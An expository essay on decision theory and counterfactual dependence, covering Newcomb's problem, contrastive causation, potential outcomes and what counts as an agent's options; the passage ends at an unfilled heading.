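# What it means for an outcome to depend on a decision: alternatives and how to choose them

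## Decisions, outcomes and the act not taken

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. An agent is anyone or anything able to deliberate and act, usually a person. Almost all advice in the field rests on claims that some outcome depends on a decision, and people make such claims every day without any theory. For example, a commuter says, "Whether I catch the train depends on whether I leave now." Suppose she leaves at once and catches it. Her claim compares what happened with an alternative that did not happen, in which she stays at home another ten minutes and misses the train. If she would have caught the train even if she had stayed, her claim was false.

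Nobody observes the morning on which the commuter leaves at a different time, so she has to imagine it. This is easy because she knows the timetable and how fast she walks. She takes the real morning, changes the time she leaves, keeps the train's departure time the same and works out the rest. But she could have imagined it differently. Suppose she is punctual and only news of a delay would keep her at the table. If she stays for that reason, she still catches the train. Most people would reject this version, and for catching trains they are probably right. In other cases it is much harder to say which version to reject, and why.

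Philosophers call a sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case" a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a sentence is true if and only if C holds in the nearest world where A holds. A world is a complete way things could go, and the nearest one is roughly the one most like ours. Both of the commuter's mornings are candidates for the nearest world in which she stays, and Stalnaker's condition doesn't determine which is nearer until someone specifies which similarities count.

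### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An outcome is a good or bad thing that ultimately matters to the agent. A state is a way the world may be that the agent doesn't control and may be unsure about. An act pairs each state with an outcome. For example, someone going for a stroll can take an umbrella or leave it at home. If she takes it, she has a comfortable walk whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she has a very comfortable walk if the day stays dry and a miserable one if it rains.

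To choose, she needs probabilities and utilities. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she believes that a state holds, and a utility measures how much she wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the very comfortable walk has a utility of 10, the comfortable one 7 and the miserable one 0, and the probability of rain is 0.4, then leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so she should take it.

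This works because umbrellas don't affect the weather. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz requires the states in any such table to be independent of the acts. A student in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ignores this condition. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether he studies. He should instead use the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he does not.

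That "if" can mean two things: the probability of a state "if" the agent acts can be how likely the state is once one learns that she acts, or how likely it would be if she were to act. A coin of unknown bias shows the difference. When it lands heads, one learns that heads is more likely on the next toss than it seemed before, though the first toss has no effect on the second. In the student's case the two readings agree, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. The main theories disagree in cases where the two readings differ.

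Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent compares acts by how well she would expect things to go if she learned that she performs each one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she compares what each act would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act does not affect. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she compares the possible outputs of her decision function, the procedure that turns her beliefs and goals into an act, supposing that each output occurs wherever anything computes that function. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT, by far the newest of the three, as a rival to the other two. They note that all three theories prescribe maximising expected utility. The theories differ in how they construct the hypothetical situation for each act.

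### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before an open box, in which she can see $1,000, and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The forecasts are very reliable, right 99% of the time in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, and the agent knows all of this.

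| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many people want to take only the closed box, because nearly everyone who does so gets a million, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets a thousand. The agent has no reason to think she is an exception.

Many others favor taking both boxes. The million is already in the closed box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In either column of the table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state. Nozick restated the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in a Scientific American column by Martin Gardner. He imagined that the closed box has a transparent far side and that someone has been staring into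 it for a week. Whatever the onlooker sees, he knows that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The two-boxer fully expects to end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Nozick had to explain this to several of Gardner's readers, who thought the two-boxer was trying to outwit the predictor. One-boxers find this position exasperating, because they see no good in a principle of choice whose followers can tell in advance that they will do worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT answer that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality, so the one-boxer's wealth is no evidence of good sense.

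Nozick offered a second case to support the two-boxing side. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship; the other did not. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick thought everyone would call it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in order to be less likely to die, since a choice of career cannot affect who one's father is. He also admitted that whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than this case may affect which answer is right. Yudkowsky and Soares think the cases do differ in a way that matters, because a predictor models how the agent reasons and the inherited or bodily causes in cases like the son's do not.

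People still disagree about Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick remarked in 1969 that people find the answer obvious but split almost evenly over what it is. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Scientific American, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both, while most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. These readers chose to write in, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample. Philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

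### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same conflict arises without a predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, described a version of the dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each player may take $1,000, which counts as defecting, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* player does not take their own $1,000.

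Now let the other player be an exact copy of the agent, in an identical room, facing the identical choice.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Agent $1,000,000; copy $1,000,000 | Agent $0; copy $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000; copy $0 | Agent $1,000; copy $1,000 |

An agent inclined to defect reasons that her choice cannot affect what her copy in the other room does, and that she gets $1,000 more by defecting whether the copy cooperates or defects. Lewis held this view no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

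An agent inclined to cooperate starts from the certainty that she and her copy are going through the same steps and will make the same choice. If both copies work reliably, two of the four outcomes in the table will never occur, including the one where she defects and collects $1,001,000. They will receive either a million dollars each or a thousand each. She therefore sees no reason to give any weight to a payoff that she is sure nobody will receive. The defector replies that she is using that payoff to work out what her own act contributes when the copy's act is held fixed, not predicting that she will receive it.

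Lewis argues that a prisoner's dilemma between replicas is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. The replica's choice can serve as the prediction because it is evidence about the original's choice. It can come before, during or after the original's choice, as long as the agent's act has no effect on whether she gets her million. Lewis answers readers who dislike reasoning about all-knowing predictors by pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", and that the other player need only be a rough replica for the conflict to arise.

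### A world with one act in it

Both disputes concern an act that the agent does not perform, and if the agent is deterministic, it is odd to ask what that act would have led to. A system is deterministic when its state at one time, together with the laws or code governing it, allows only one continuation. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on a discussion forum, reduces the situation to two short computer programs. The agent program returns a number that stands for an action, and the world program calls the agent and returns the resulting utility. Suppose that the agent's code leads it to return 1, and the world then returns 1,000. Running the programs again gives the same result. No run shows what the world would have returned if the agent had returned 2, because this agent never returns 2. A programmer can edit the agent and run the world again, but that run would involve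 a different agent.

People are in the same position if the laws of nature are deterministic. The past and the laws together then fix what the commuter does that morning, so if she had done otherwise, it seems that something in the past or the laws would have had to be different too. Schwarz, discussing work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, describes two convictions that are in tension here: that no law of nature would have been violated had you chosen differently, and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow argues that one can keep both, but Schwarz is not convinced. Even if determinism is false and the past left open whether she would go or stay, she still did only one of them, so there is no record of the other.

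She could experiment by staying for a second cup tomorrow and seeing whether she misses the train. To learn anything about today from the result, she would have to judge that the two mornings are alike in the respects that matter, so she would already need a view about which respects those are. Even complete records of past cases may be little help. In Newcomb's problem, both sides accept the predictor's whole history but disagree about what this player would have received had she chosen differently.

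Anyone who makes a claim about the act not taken has to specify what varies, over what range, and what rule assigns an outcome to each alternative.

The thing that varies might be the movement of the agent's hand, with everything earlier held fixed, or her psychological makeup, or the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed. The range is the set of alternatives, including the actual one. Even in Newcomb's problem, people do not always consider just two alternatives. One of Gardner's readers would have taken only the open box, and another would have offered, before choosing, to sell a bystander the contents for $10,000, whatever they turned out to be. The outcome rule assigns an outcome, or a probability distribution over outcomes, to each alternative in the range.

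An agent picks up both boxes and finds $1,000. Whether she would have been richer with the closed box alone depends on what we change and what we hold fixed when we construct the alternative. If we change only the movement of her hand and keep the prediction as it was, the closed box is still empty and she would have gone home with nothing. If we change the makeup that the predictor examined and let an accurate prediction follow from it, she would have gone home with $1,000,000.

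## The form of a dependence claim

A doctor gives a patient 100 mg of a drug, and the patient recovers. Suppose that 200 mg would also have cured him and that without the drug he would have stayed ill. His recovery depended on the dose compared with taking no drug, but not compared with taking 200 mg, even though the facts about the drug are the same in both comparisons.

Let *S* be the set of alternatives and *f* the outcome rule, so that *f*(*x*) is the outcome of alternative *x*. An outcome depends on a decision, relative to *S* and *f*, if and only if *S* contains two alternatives with different outcomes. In the example, *f*(0) is staying ill, while *f*(100) and *f*(200) are both recovery, so the outcome depends on the decision relative to {0, 100} but not relative to {100, 200}.

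Since *S* always includes the actual alternative, one alternative whose outcome differs from the actual outcome is enough to show dependence. If there is none, every alternative has the actual outcome and *f* is constant. Adding alternatives can therefore create a dependence but never remove one. For example, recovery still depends on the dose relative to {0, 100, 200}, because this set also allows the comparison with 0.

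Whether an outcome depends on a decision also varies with how finely one describes the outcome. If the patient recovers in six days on 100 mg and in four days on 200 mg, then relative to {100, 200} the date of his recovery depends on the dose, but whether he recovers does not. If the drug works only some of the time, *f* can assign each dose a probability of recovery, and recovery then depends on the dose if those probabilities differ.

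### Lewis's 1973 definition

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a stricter definition. He took two equally large families of propositions, A1, A2, … and C1, C2, …, where no two members of the same family can be true together. The C's depend counterfactually on the A's if and only if C1 would be true if A1 were true, C2 would be true if A2 were true, and so on. In one of his examples, a working barometer would have shown a different reading for each pressure the air might have had.

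Under this definition no two alternatives can share an outcome, so the three doses don't satisfy it. The strictness makes sense for an instrument, since a barometer that stuck at one reading except in a hurricane would have a non-constant rule, but nobody could use it to measure pressure. Lewis thought that control also involves dependence over a fairly wide range of alternatives: the outcome depends on what the agent does, and what she does depends on which outcome she wants. A weaker condition is enough for an agent facing a single choice. She wants to know whether anything she might do would change the outcome, and it doesn't matter if several of her acts would have the same outcome.

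When there are only two alternatives and two outcomes, the definitions coincide, because a non-constant rule must give each alternative a different outcome. Lewis used this case to define causal dependence. An event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* if and only if *e* would occur if *c* did and would not occur if *c* did not. When both events actually occur, *e* depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred without *c*.

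### Contrasts

"If the patient had not taken 100 mg" leaves open what he takes instead. Several philosophers have proposed that a causal claim should specify such alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Bas van Fraassen's work inspired the form "C caused E rather than E\*", which adds an alternative to the effect. Christopher Hitchcock's work inspired "C rather than C\* caused E", which adds an alternative to the cause. Jonathan Schaffer defended adding both, as in "C rather than C\* caused E rather than E\*". His *Causal Contextualism* gives a rough test for such claims: E\* would have occurred if C\* had. This is a dependence claim about the set {C, C\*} that specifies the outcome of each alternative.

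Schaffer illustrates the contrastive form with a railway switch. The "broken" setting sends a train to disaster, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there swiftly. Someone sets the switch to local. Setting it to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express did not, since they would have arrived anyway, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than swiftly. Setting it to local rather than express also did not cause them to arrive slowly rather than be derailed, because the express setting would not have derailed them. A contrastive claim is therefore true only if the alternative decision it names would have led to the alternative outcome it names.

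Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows C\* and E\* to be sets of events. He holds that causation is well defined only if all the members of C\* lead to members of E\* or none of them do. Suppose that a patient recovers after taking 100 mg, that C\* contains 0 mg and 200 mg, and that E\* contains only staying ill. Suppose also that one of the alternative doses would have left him ill and the other would have cured him. Then the question of whether taking 100 mg rather than one of the other doses caused him to recover rather than stay ill has no answer. Under the non-constancy definition, recovery does depend on the dose, because a single alternative with a different outcome is enough. Northcott notes that his account reduces to Lewis's if C\* is the absence of C. But he thinks that what would follow from a bare absence is generally unclear until someone tacitly assumes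 a particular alternative.

### The captain's order and the *Empire Jamaica*

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, describes two assassins, Captain and Assistant, who are trying to kill Victim. Captain yells "Fire!" and Assistant fires. Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock asked numerous colleagues whether the order caused Victim to survive. Many had no clear view, and the rest split evenly. Those with a fairly clear view often said that their view reversed when they heard the details in a different order.

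The lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* separate two alternatives that people may have in mind.

| Captain | Assistant | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Yells the order (actual) | Fires | Ducks and survives |
| Gives no order | Does not fire | Survives |
| Gives a silent order | Fires | Has no warning and dies |

Victim's survival does not depend on what Captain does when the alternatives are yelling and giving no order, but it does when they are yelling and giving a silent order.

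Hitchcock instead thinks that, since everyone agrees about the counterfactuals in the story, there is nothing further to discover by asking whether the order *really* caused the survival. He adds that if Captain wanted Victim to live, yelling was no more rational than withholding the order. That is true, but only because he compares yelling with withholding. If Captain had to give the order and could choose only how, yelling was the better way to keep Victim alive. Northcott also disagrees with Hitchcock, and thinks a causal claim can sometimes be very informative about whether Captain deserves praise or acted rationally.

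The captain's alternatives come from details of the story, but in court the alternatives often come from a legal norm. The owners of a ship, the *Empire Jamaica*, sent it to sea without properly licensed officers. It was later involved in a collision while the pilot, who was unlicensed but generally competent, was napping. According to *Contrastive Causation*, which takes the case from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if the owners had acted lawfully. It does not matter whether they knew the law or whether acting lawfully was an option for them. If no licensed officer had been willing to sail, the owners could not have put one on board, but a court could still ask whether having one on board would have prevented the collision.

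Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts implicitly make this kind of comparison in liability cases. Lawyers usually ask whether the damage would have occurred "but for" the defendant's breach of duty. He suggests asking instead whether the plaintiff would have met a better fate if the defendant had acted lawfully. Even then, there can be more than one lawful alternative. The owners could have obeyed the licensing rule either by sailing with licensed officers or by keeping the ship in port. Staying in port would have prevented the collision, but sailing with a licensed pilot might not have, because a licensed pilot could also have fallen asleep on watch.

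### Whether causal claims need a contrast

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue that "C caused E" can be true or false without any contrast supplied by the conversation. They agree that causes make a difference, so they also compare C with alternatives, but they hold that the circumstances and general human norms determine which alternatives are relevant. Roughly, C is a cause of E if both occur and at least one relevant alternative to C would have led to something significantly different from E.

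On their view, the relevant alternatives to C always include its complete absence and everything in between. If an assassin puts 10 mg of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alternatives include 9 mg, 8 mg and so on down to none. By the same reasoning, 0 mg is a relevant alternative to the patient's 100 mg, so the drug caused his recovery regardless of who is asking.

Northcott tells the captain's case in two ways to support the contrastive view. In one version, a crowd is carrying Victim out of range, and Captain has lost sight of Assistant and must yell to have any chance of killing Victim. Victim would have escaped without the yell, so the yell does not seem to cause his survival. In the other version, the assassins have plenty of time on a balcony, and Captain yells on impulse just before giving the silent signal they had agreed on. Here the yell does seem to cause Victim's survival.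 Montminy and Russo accept both verdicts but object that Northcott has changed the events. To show that causal claims vary with conversational context, he would have to keep the events the same and change only what the speakers have in mind.

Schaffer had already offered cases of that kind. Forest rangers would deny that oxygen caused a forest fire, while visitors from Venus, surprised by the Earth's atmosphere, might say that it did. The usual explanation is that oxygen did cause the fire but the rangers consider this irrelevant. Schaffer replies that irrelevant truths do not normally sound false, and that people do not normally deny them outright, as the rangers would. Adding "but I don't mean to suggest that the lightning played no role" hardly makes the oxygen claim more acceptable to them.

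Montminy and Russo respond to a related group of Schaffer's examples, in which stressing a different word makes a causal claim sound false. They point out that stress has the same effect on claims that aren't causal. "A nugget of gold extracted *at noon* has atomic number 79" sounds wrong because the stress suggests that the time matters, but the sentence is true. This is a good answer to the examples about stress, but it helps less with the rangers, who can deny that oxygen caused the fire without stressing any particular word.

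Contrastivists have their own difficulty, because a bad enough alternative can make almost anything a cause. In an example from *Contrastive Causation*, someone eats a full English breakfast and then gives a talk. If he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, he would not have given the talk, but few people would say that the breakfast caused the talk. The slides conclude that in most cases contrasts help only with an account of which ones are admissible. They hold that the context of a claim determines which contrasts are admissible, and that contrasts are redundant once the context is given.

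An agent making a decision can mostly ignore this dispute about the word "cause". A doctor choosing between 100 mg and 200 mg learns little from being told that 100 mg would cause recovery in Montminy and Russo's sense. The claim is true because of what would happen at 0 mg, a dose she is not considering.

### Causes on which the outcome does not depend

Even when everyone agrees on the alternatives, an outcome may not depend on its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins, A and B, who take aim at a dictator. A shoots him dead, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull the trigger. If A had not fired, B would have. The death therefore does not depend on whether A fires, though A caused it.

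Lewis dealt with such cases by defining a cause as something connected to its effect by a chain of dependence. By the time A's bullet is in mid-air, B has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A's firing. Lewis set aside cases where two causes have an equal claim, such as two assassins shooting at once when either shot would have been enough, because he had no firm opinion about them. In those cases, the death depends on what the assassins do together, relative to an alternative in which neither shoots, but not on either shot alone.

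For the purpose of choosing, dependence is what matters. If A comes to want the dictator alive, lowering her gun will not save him.

Dependence can also occur without causation. Lewis's example is that the laws of planetary motion may depend counterfactually on the strength of gravity, though nobody would call this causal. He therefore limited his account of causal dependence to distinct events.

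### What one observation leaves open

In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) show how little a single case reveals by counting the possible outcome rules. If there are *a* alternatives and each can have any of *r* outcomes, whatever the others have, there are *r*ᵃ possible rules.

Heckerman and Shachter treat a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible decision as a state of the world, in Savage's sense. In Savage's example, a cook is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette, and the state is whether the egg is good, which someone can observe. In many cases, nobody can observe the state. Heckerman and Shachter consider a smoker who can continue or quit, and who may or may not get cancer. With two choices and two possible outcomes for each, there are 2² = 4 rules.

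| Rule | If he continues | If he quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets cancer | Stays free of it |
| 2 | Stays free of it | Stays free of it |
| 3 | Gets cancer | Gets cancer |
| 4 | Stays free of it | Gets cancer |

Suppose that he quits and does not get cancer. This eliminates rules 3 and 4, but he will never know whether rule 1 holds and quitting saved him, or rule 2 holds and he would have been fine anyway.

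With *a* alternatives and *r* possible outcomes, observing the act and its outcome fixes the rule's value for one alternative. The other *a* − 1 values remain open, so *r*ᵃ⁻¹ rules fit the observation. Exactly one of these is constant, the one that gives every alternative the actual outcome. So if there are at least two alternatives and two outcomes, the observation is always compatible with both dependence and its absence.

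With three alternative doses, there are 2³ = 8 possible rules for which doses lead to the patient's recovery. If nobody knows what the other two doses would have done, his recovery on 100 mg leaves four of them.

| 0 mg | 100 mg (actual) | 200 mg | Pairs relative to which recovery depends on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Recovers | Recovers | {0, 100} |
| Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Neither |
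| Ill | Recovers | Ill | {0, 100} and {100, 200} |
| Recovers | Recovers | Ill | {100, 200} |

With five alternatives and three outcomes, there would be 243 rules at the start and 81 after the observation.

Assumptions can reduce the number further. In another of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a physician decides whether to recommend a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover. Two acts and four combined outcomes give 4² = 16 rules. Heckerman and Shachter declare four of these impossible, because in those cases the recommendation would change whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment.

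Suppose the physician recommends the treatment, and the patient takes it and recovers. Four of the sixteen rules fit these facts, and the assumption removes one of them. The patient would have recovered without the recommendation under two of the remaining three rules, but not under the third. The assumption comes from a view about how recommendations work, not from observing this patient.

### Correlation and potential outcomes

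Data on many patients do not remove the problem. Suppose that half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who go without it. Perhaps half of all patients would recover either way and the other half never would, so that nobody's recovery depends on the drug. Or the drug might cure half of them and prevent the other half from recovering, so that everybody's recovery depends on it. A perfect trial would produce the same figures in both cases.

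Heckerman and Shachter make a similar point with a bet on a fair coin, tossed by someone who does not know the bet. However the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so winning depends on the bet. But the probability of winning is one half whichever side the gambler picks, so winning is uncorrelated with the bet. The conclusion that winning depends on the bet also depends on the outcome rule, which varies with the bet if it holds fixed how the coin lands but is constant if it assigns each bet only a probability of winning.

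Correlation can also exist without dependence. Lung cancer is correlated with stained teeth, but, as Hitchcock notes, whitening one's teeth does not prevent lung cancer. Heckerman and Shachter assume that an agent's decision carries no information about the state, and prove that a variable is uncorrelated with the decision if, in every possible state, it would be the same whatever she chose. Their assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the state includes the contents of the closed box, because the agent's choice carries information about those contents.

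Statisticians write an outcome rule as a list of potential outcomes, one for each decision. *Y*(0) could be a patient's outcome on the standard treatment and *Y*(1) the same patient's outcome on an experimental drug. We can observe only one of these for any patient. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use such lists to defend utilities that depend partly on what would have happened under other decisions. For example, a physician might think it worse to kill a patient with the experimental drug than to let a patient die whom the drug would have saved.

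Critics had argued that preferences like these are incoherent. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility when defined over whole lists of potential outcomes. They can violate the axioms when defined only over the outcomes that actually occur.

The right decision may then depend on how the potential outcomes are related, which the data do not show. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which a player must play one of two games of Russian roulette. The riskier game kills with probability 1/6 and the safer one with probability 1/7. Her utility is 1 if she survives the riskier game but would have died in the safer one, 0.5 if she survives the safer game but would have died in the riskier one, and 0 otherwise.

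If the two potential outcomes are independent, the probability that she would survive only the riskier game is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The probability that she would survive only the safer game is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, which the factor of 0.5 reduces to an expected utility of 3/42. She should therefore play the riskier game. Gelman and Mikhaeil call this conclusion nonsensical. Koch and colleagues agree that it looks nonsensical for Russian roulette, but think the same preferences are reasonable for a judge who would rather risk a new offence than impose cash bail unnecessarily.

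Suppose instead that anyone who would survive the riskier game would also survive the safer one. Then she has no chance of surviving only the riskier game and a 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 chance of surviving only the safer one, so she should play the safer game. The chance of dying in each game is the same under both suppositions, so we couldn't tell from any record of deaths which one is true.

Koch and colleagues begin with a fixed set of decisions and, for each unit, a complete list of what each decision would lead to. Their axioms concern how to rank policies given these lists. Before applying the axioms, one has to settle which decisions belong in the set and what determines the right outcome to list for a decision that nobody took.

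## Which acts count as alternatives

The rules of roulette determine which bets a gambler can place, but no rules list the options of a hiker at a junction. She can turn left or right, but she could also sit down and try to prove a mathematical conjecture, and there are countless ways of turning left. Theories of choice usually start from a ready-made list of options, and *Options as mentalia* (2026) says there is little philosophical work on where that list comes from. A court may compare an act with something the agent could not have done, but an agent who is still deciding needs alternatives she can choose.

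### What a set of options must satisfy

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts with what it means to say that an agent "can" do something. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, while the way the hiker turns at the junction depends on her beliefs and desires. Schwarz counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do something, in the sense that matters for choice, if an available decision would bring it about. In this sense, people can do many things that they never do, even if determinism is true.

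The agent must be able to bring about each option. Otherwise, the best option under the theory might be one she can't take, such as flying when she is a hiker on foot. The set must also cover every decision available to her, so a list that contains only "turn left" is incomplete if she can also turn right.

Options should exclude one another as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces this demand to a dispute about utilitarianism. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. If the best thing a teacher can do is open the window and shut the door, then he ought to do each, so each must have better results than any alternative, including the other. Lars Bergström replied that the teacher can do both, so the two acts are not alternatives.

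The last demand is that the agent be sure she can do the act. Suppose she finds a shrub whose berries are blueberries, but she thinks they are probably poisonous tutsan berries. Eating a blueberry is worth 10 to her, poisoning −100 and eating nothing 0, and she gives blueberries a probability of 0.2. If "eat a blueberry" is one of her options, its expected utility is 10, because the act rules out eating a tutsan berry, and she maximizes expected utility by choosing it. The expected utility of "eat a berry from this shrub" is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78. She should clearly leave the berries alone, so "eat a blueberry" does not belong on the list, even though she can do it.

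Requiring the agent to be sure she can do an act is not enough. Suppose she has two berries and knows that one is a blueberry, but not which. She is sure she can eat the blueberry, since one of her two possible decisions would lead to it. But she can't become sure that she is eating it just by deciding. Schwarz therefore considers a stricter condition, on which something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by deciding.

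This condition is in tension with the demand for coverage. Schwarz borrows an example from Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He controls his joints so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations. The description "shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these configurations. A list of exact joint torques would, but he doesn't know which torques he is producing. If the exact configurations were his options, he would be irrational not to win a prize offered for one of them.

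An agent usually can't be sure of a description that is specific enough to tell her acts apart.

### From crossing the creek to deciding to cross

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, shows a problem with counting ordinary acts as alternatives. Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, which would be better than turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. The expected utility of fording the creek leaves out the possibility that she tries and gets swept away, because then she would not have forded it. So expected utility theory tells her to ford the creek, which Hedden thinks is wrong.

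Schwarz says that someone who is unsure whether a button is a light switch should not count "turning on the light by pressing the button" as an option. The more cautious description, "pressing the button", is better, but she may not be sure that she can do that either.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, builds options out of small bodily movements. Each option specifies what the agent will do, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot first is therefore a different option from setting off with the right. The options exclude one another and are divided as finely as the agent's control over her body allows. Koon admits that this produces a very large number of options, but suspects that any fully spelled-out account has the same problem.

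Schwarz has a more serious objection to counting movements as options. He is almost sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working. If we suppose that he raises his arms, we must also suppose that he is not paralysed. So if raising them were an option, his wish not to be paralysed would seem to give him a reason to do it, even though it does nothing to prevent paralysis.

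One could count tryings, rather than bodily movements, as the alternatives. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) discusses Benny, who hasn't noticed that Mary has strapped down his right arm. When he decides to raise it, his nerves fire and his muscles contract, but the arm doesn't move. On the account Mullen favours, these nerve firings and contractions are his trying. The straps don't stop Benny from trying, but nerve damage could, so he can't be certain that he will try, just as he can't be certain that his arm will move.

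Hedden goes further and limits options to decisions. On his theory, an agent's options are the mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such" that she is able to bring about. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the expected utility of that decision includes the chance of drowning. Hedden also wants two people with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options, since otherwise neither could tell what she ought to do. He thinks decisions meet this requirement. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, for example, you can make any decision that you do not believe would be ineffective, so your beliefs determine which decisions you can make.

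Koon disagrees. Suppose a man can decide to invest his savings or to buy lottery tickets. He thinks he could also decide to jump into a woodchipper, but an unseen guardian angel would alter his brain before he made that decision. That decision is therefore not available to him, though his beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the angel. Hedden answers similar cases by saying that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone monitored by such a being. But if the man buys lottery tickets, he seems just as open to criticism as anyone else who could have invested.

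Koon then generalises the argument. Any agent could have an exact mental duplicate who dies in the next instant, before she can decide anything, and who therefore has no options. If people in the same mental state always have the same options, nobody has any. This is a strong argument against making options depend only on the agent's mental state. It also shows that people can be wrong about which decisions are open to them, just as they can be wrong about what their muscles can do. But it doesn't rule out the view that options are decisions.

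Mullen holds that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. When she is unsure of her ability to decide, he takes her options to be counterfactuals, and he accepts that such options are not like actions. Neither version obviously helps with the case of the marksman, who decides to shoot at the target but chooses a particular way of shooting that ordinary language has no words for.

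Schwarz develops his own proposal using a robot whose motor command usually moves it to the left, but may not if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. Jeffrey had suggested treating an option as a gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But the robot then needs a way to work out which gambles are available, and the probabilities change when it learns that the floor is wet. Schwarz instead gives each command its own tag in the robot's probability function, and the tag doesn't describe anything. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left after choosing that tag, and under what conditions this fails.

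He thinks we should model people in the same way. Every internal state that can control behaviour gets a tag, a "virtual" option proposition, and the agent becomes certain of the tag when she chooses it. The marksman can have thousands of tags without knowing anything about his joint torques. An agent can also become certain of a tag without ruling out paralysis. This resolves the conflict better than the other proposals, because there can be as many tags as the agent has decisions, and none of them is a claim about the world.

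It does not cover every case. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. This seems to be a reason not to decide to turn left. But if we suppose that she does decide to turn left, the demon has not stopped her, so the calculation leaves out the danger, much as Jane's left out drowning. Schwarz finds this worrying and suggests restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

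Schwarz doesn't ask anyone to give advice in meaningless tags, which would be impossible. "Eat a berry from this shrub" will usually do, because how the agent picks the berry hardly matters and including the remote possibility of paralysis would not change the advice. This suggests that, in practice, options are divided finely enough when dividing them further would make no difference to what the agent should do.

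### Professor Procrastinate

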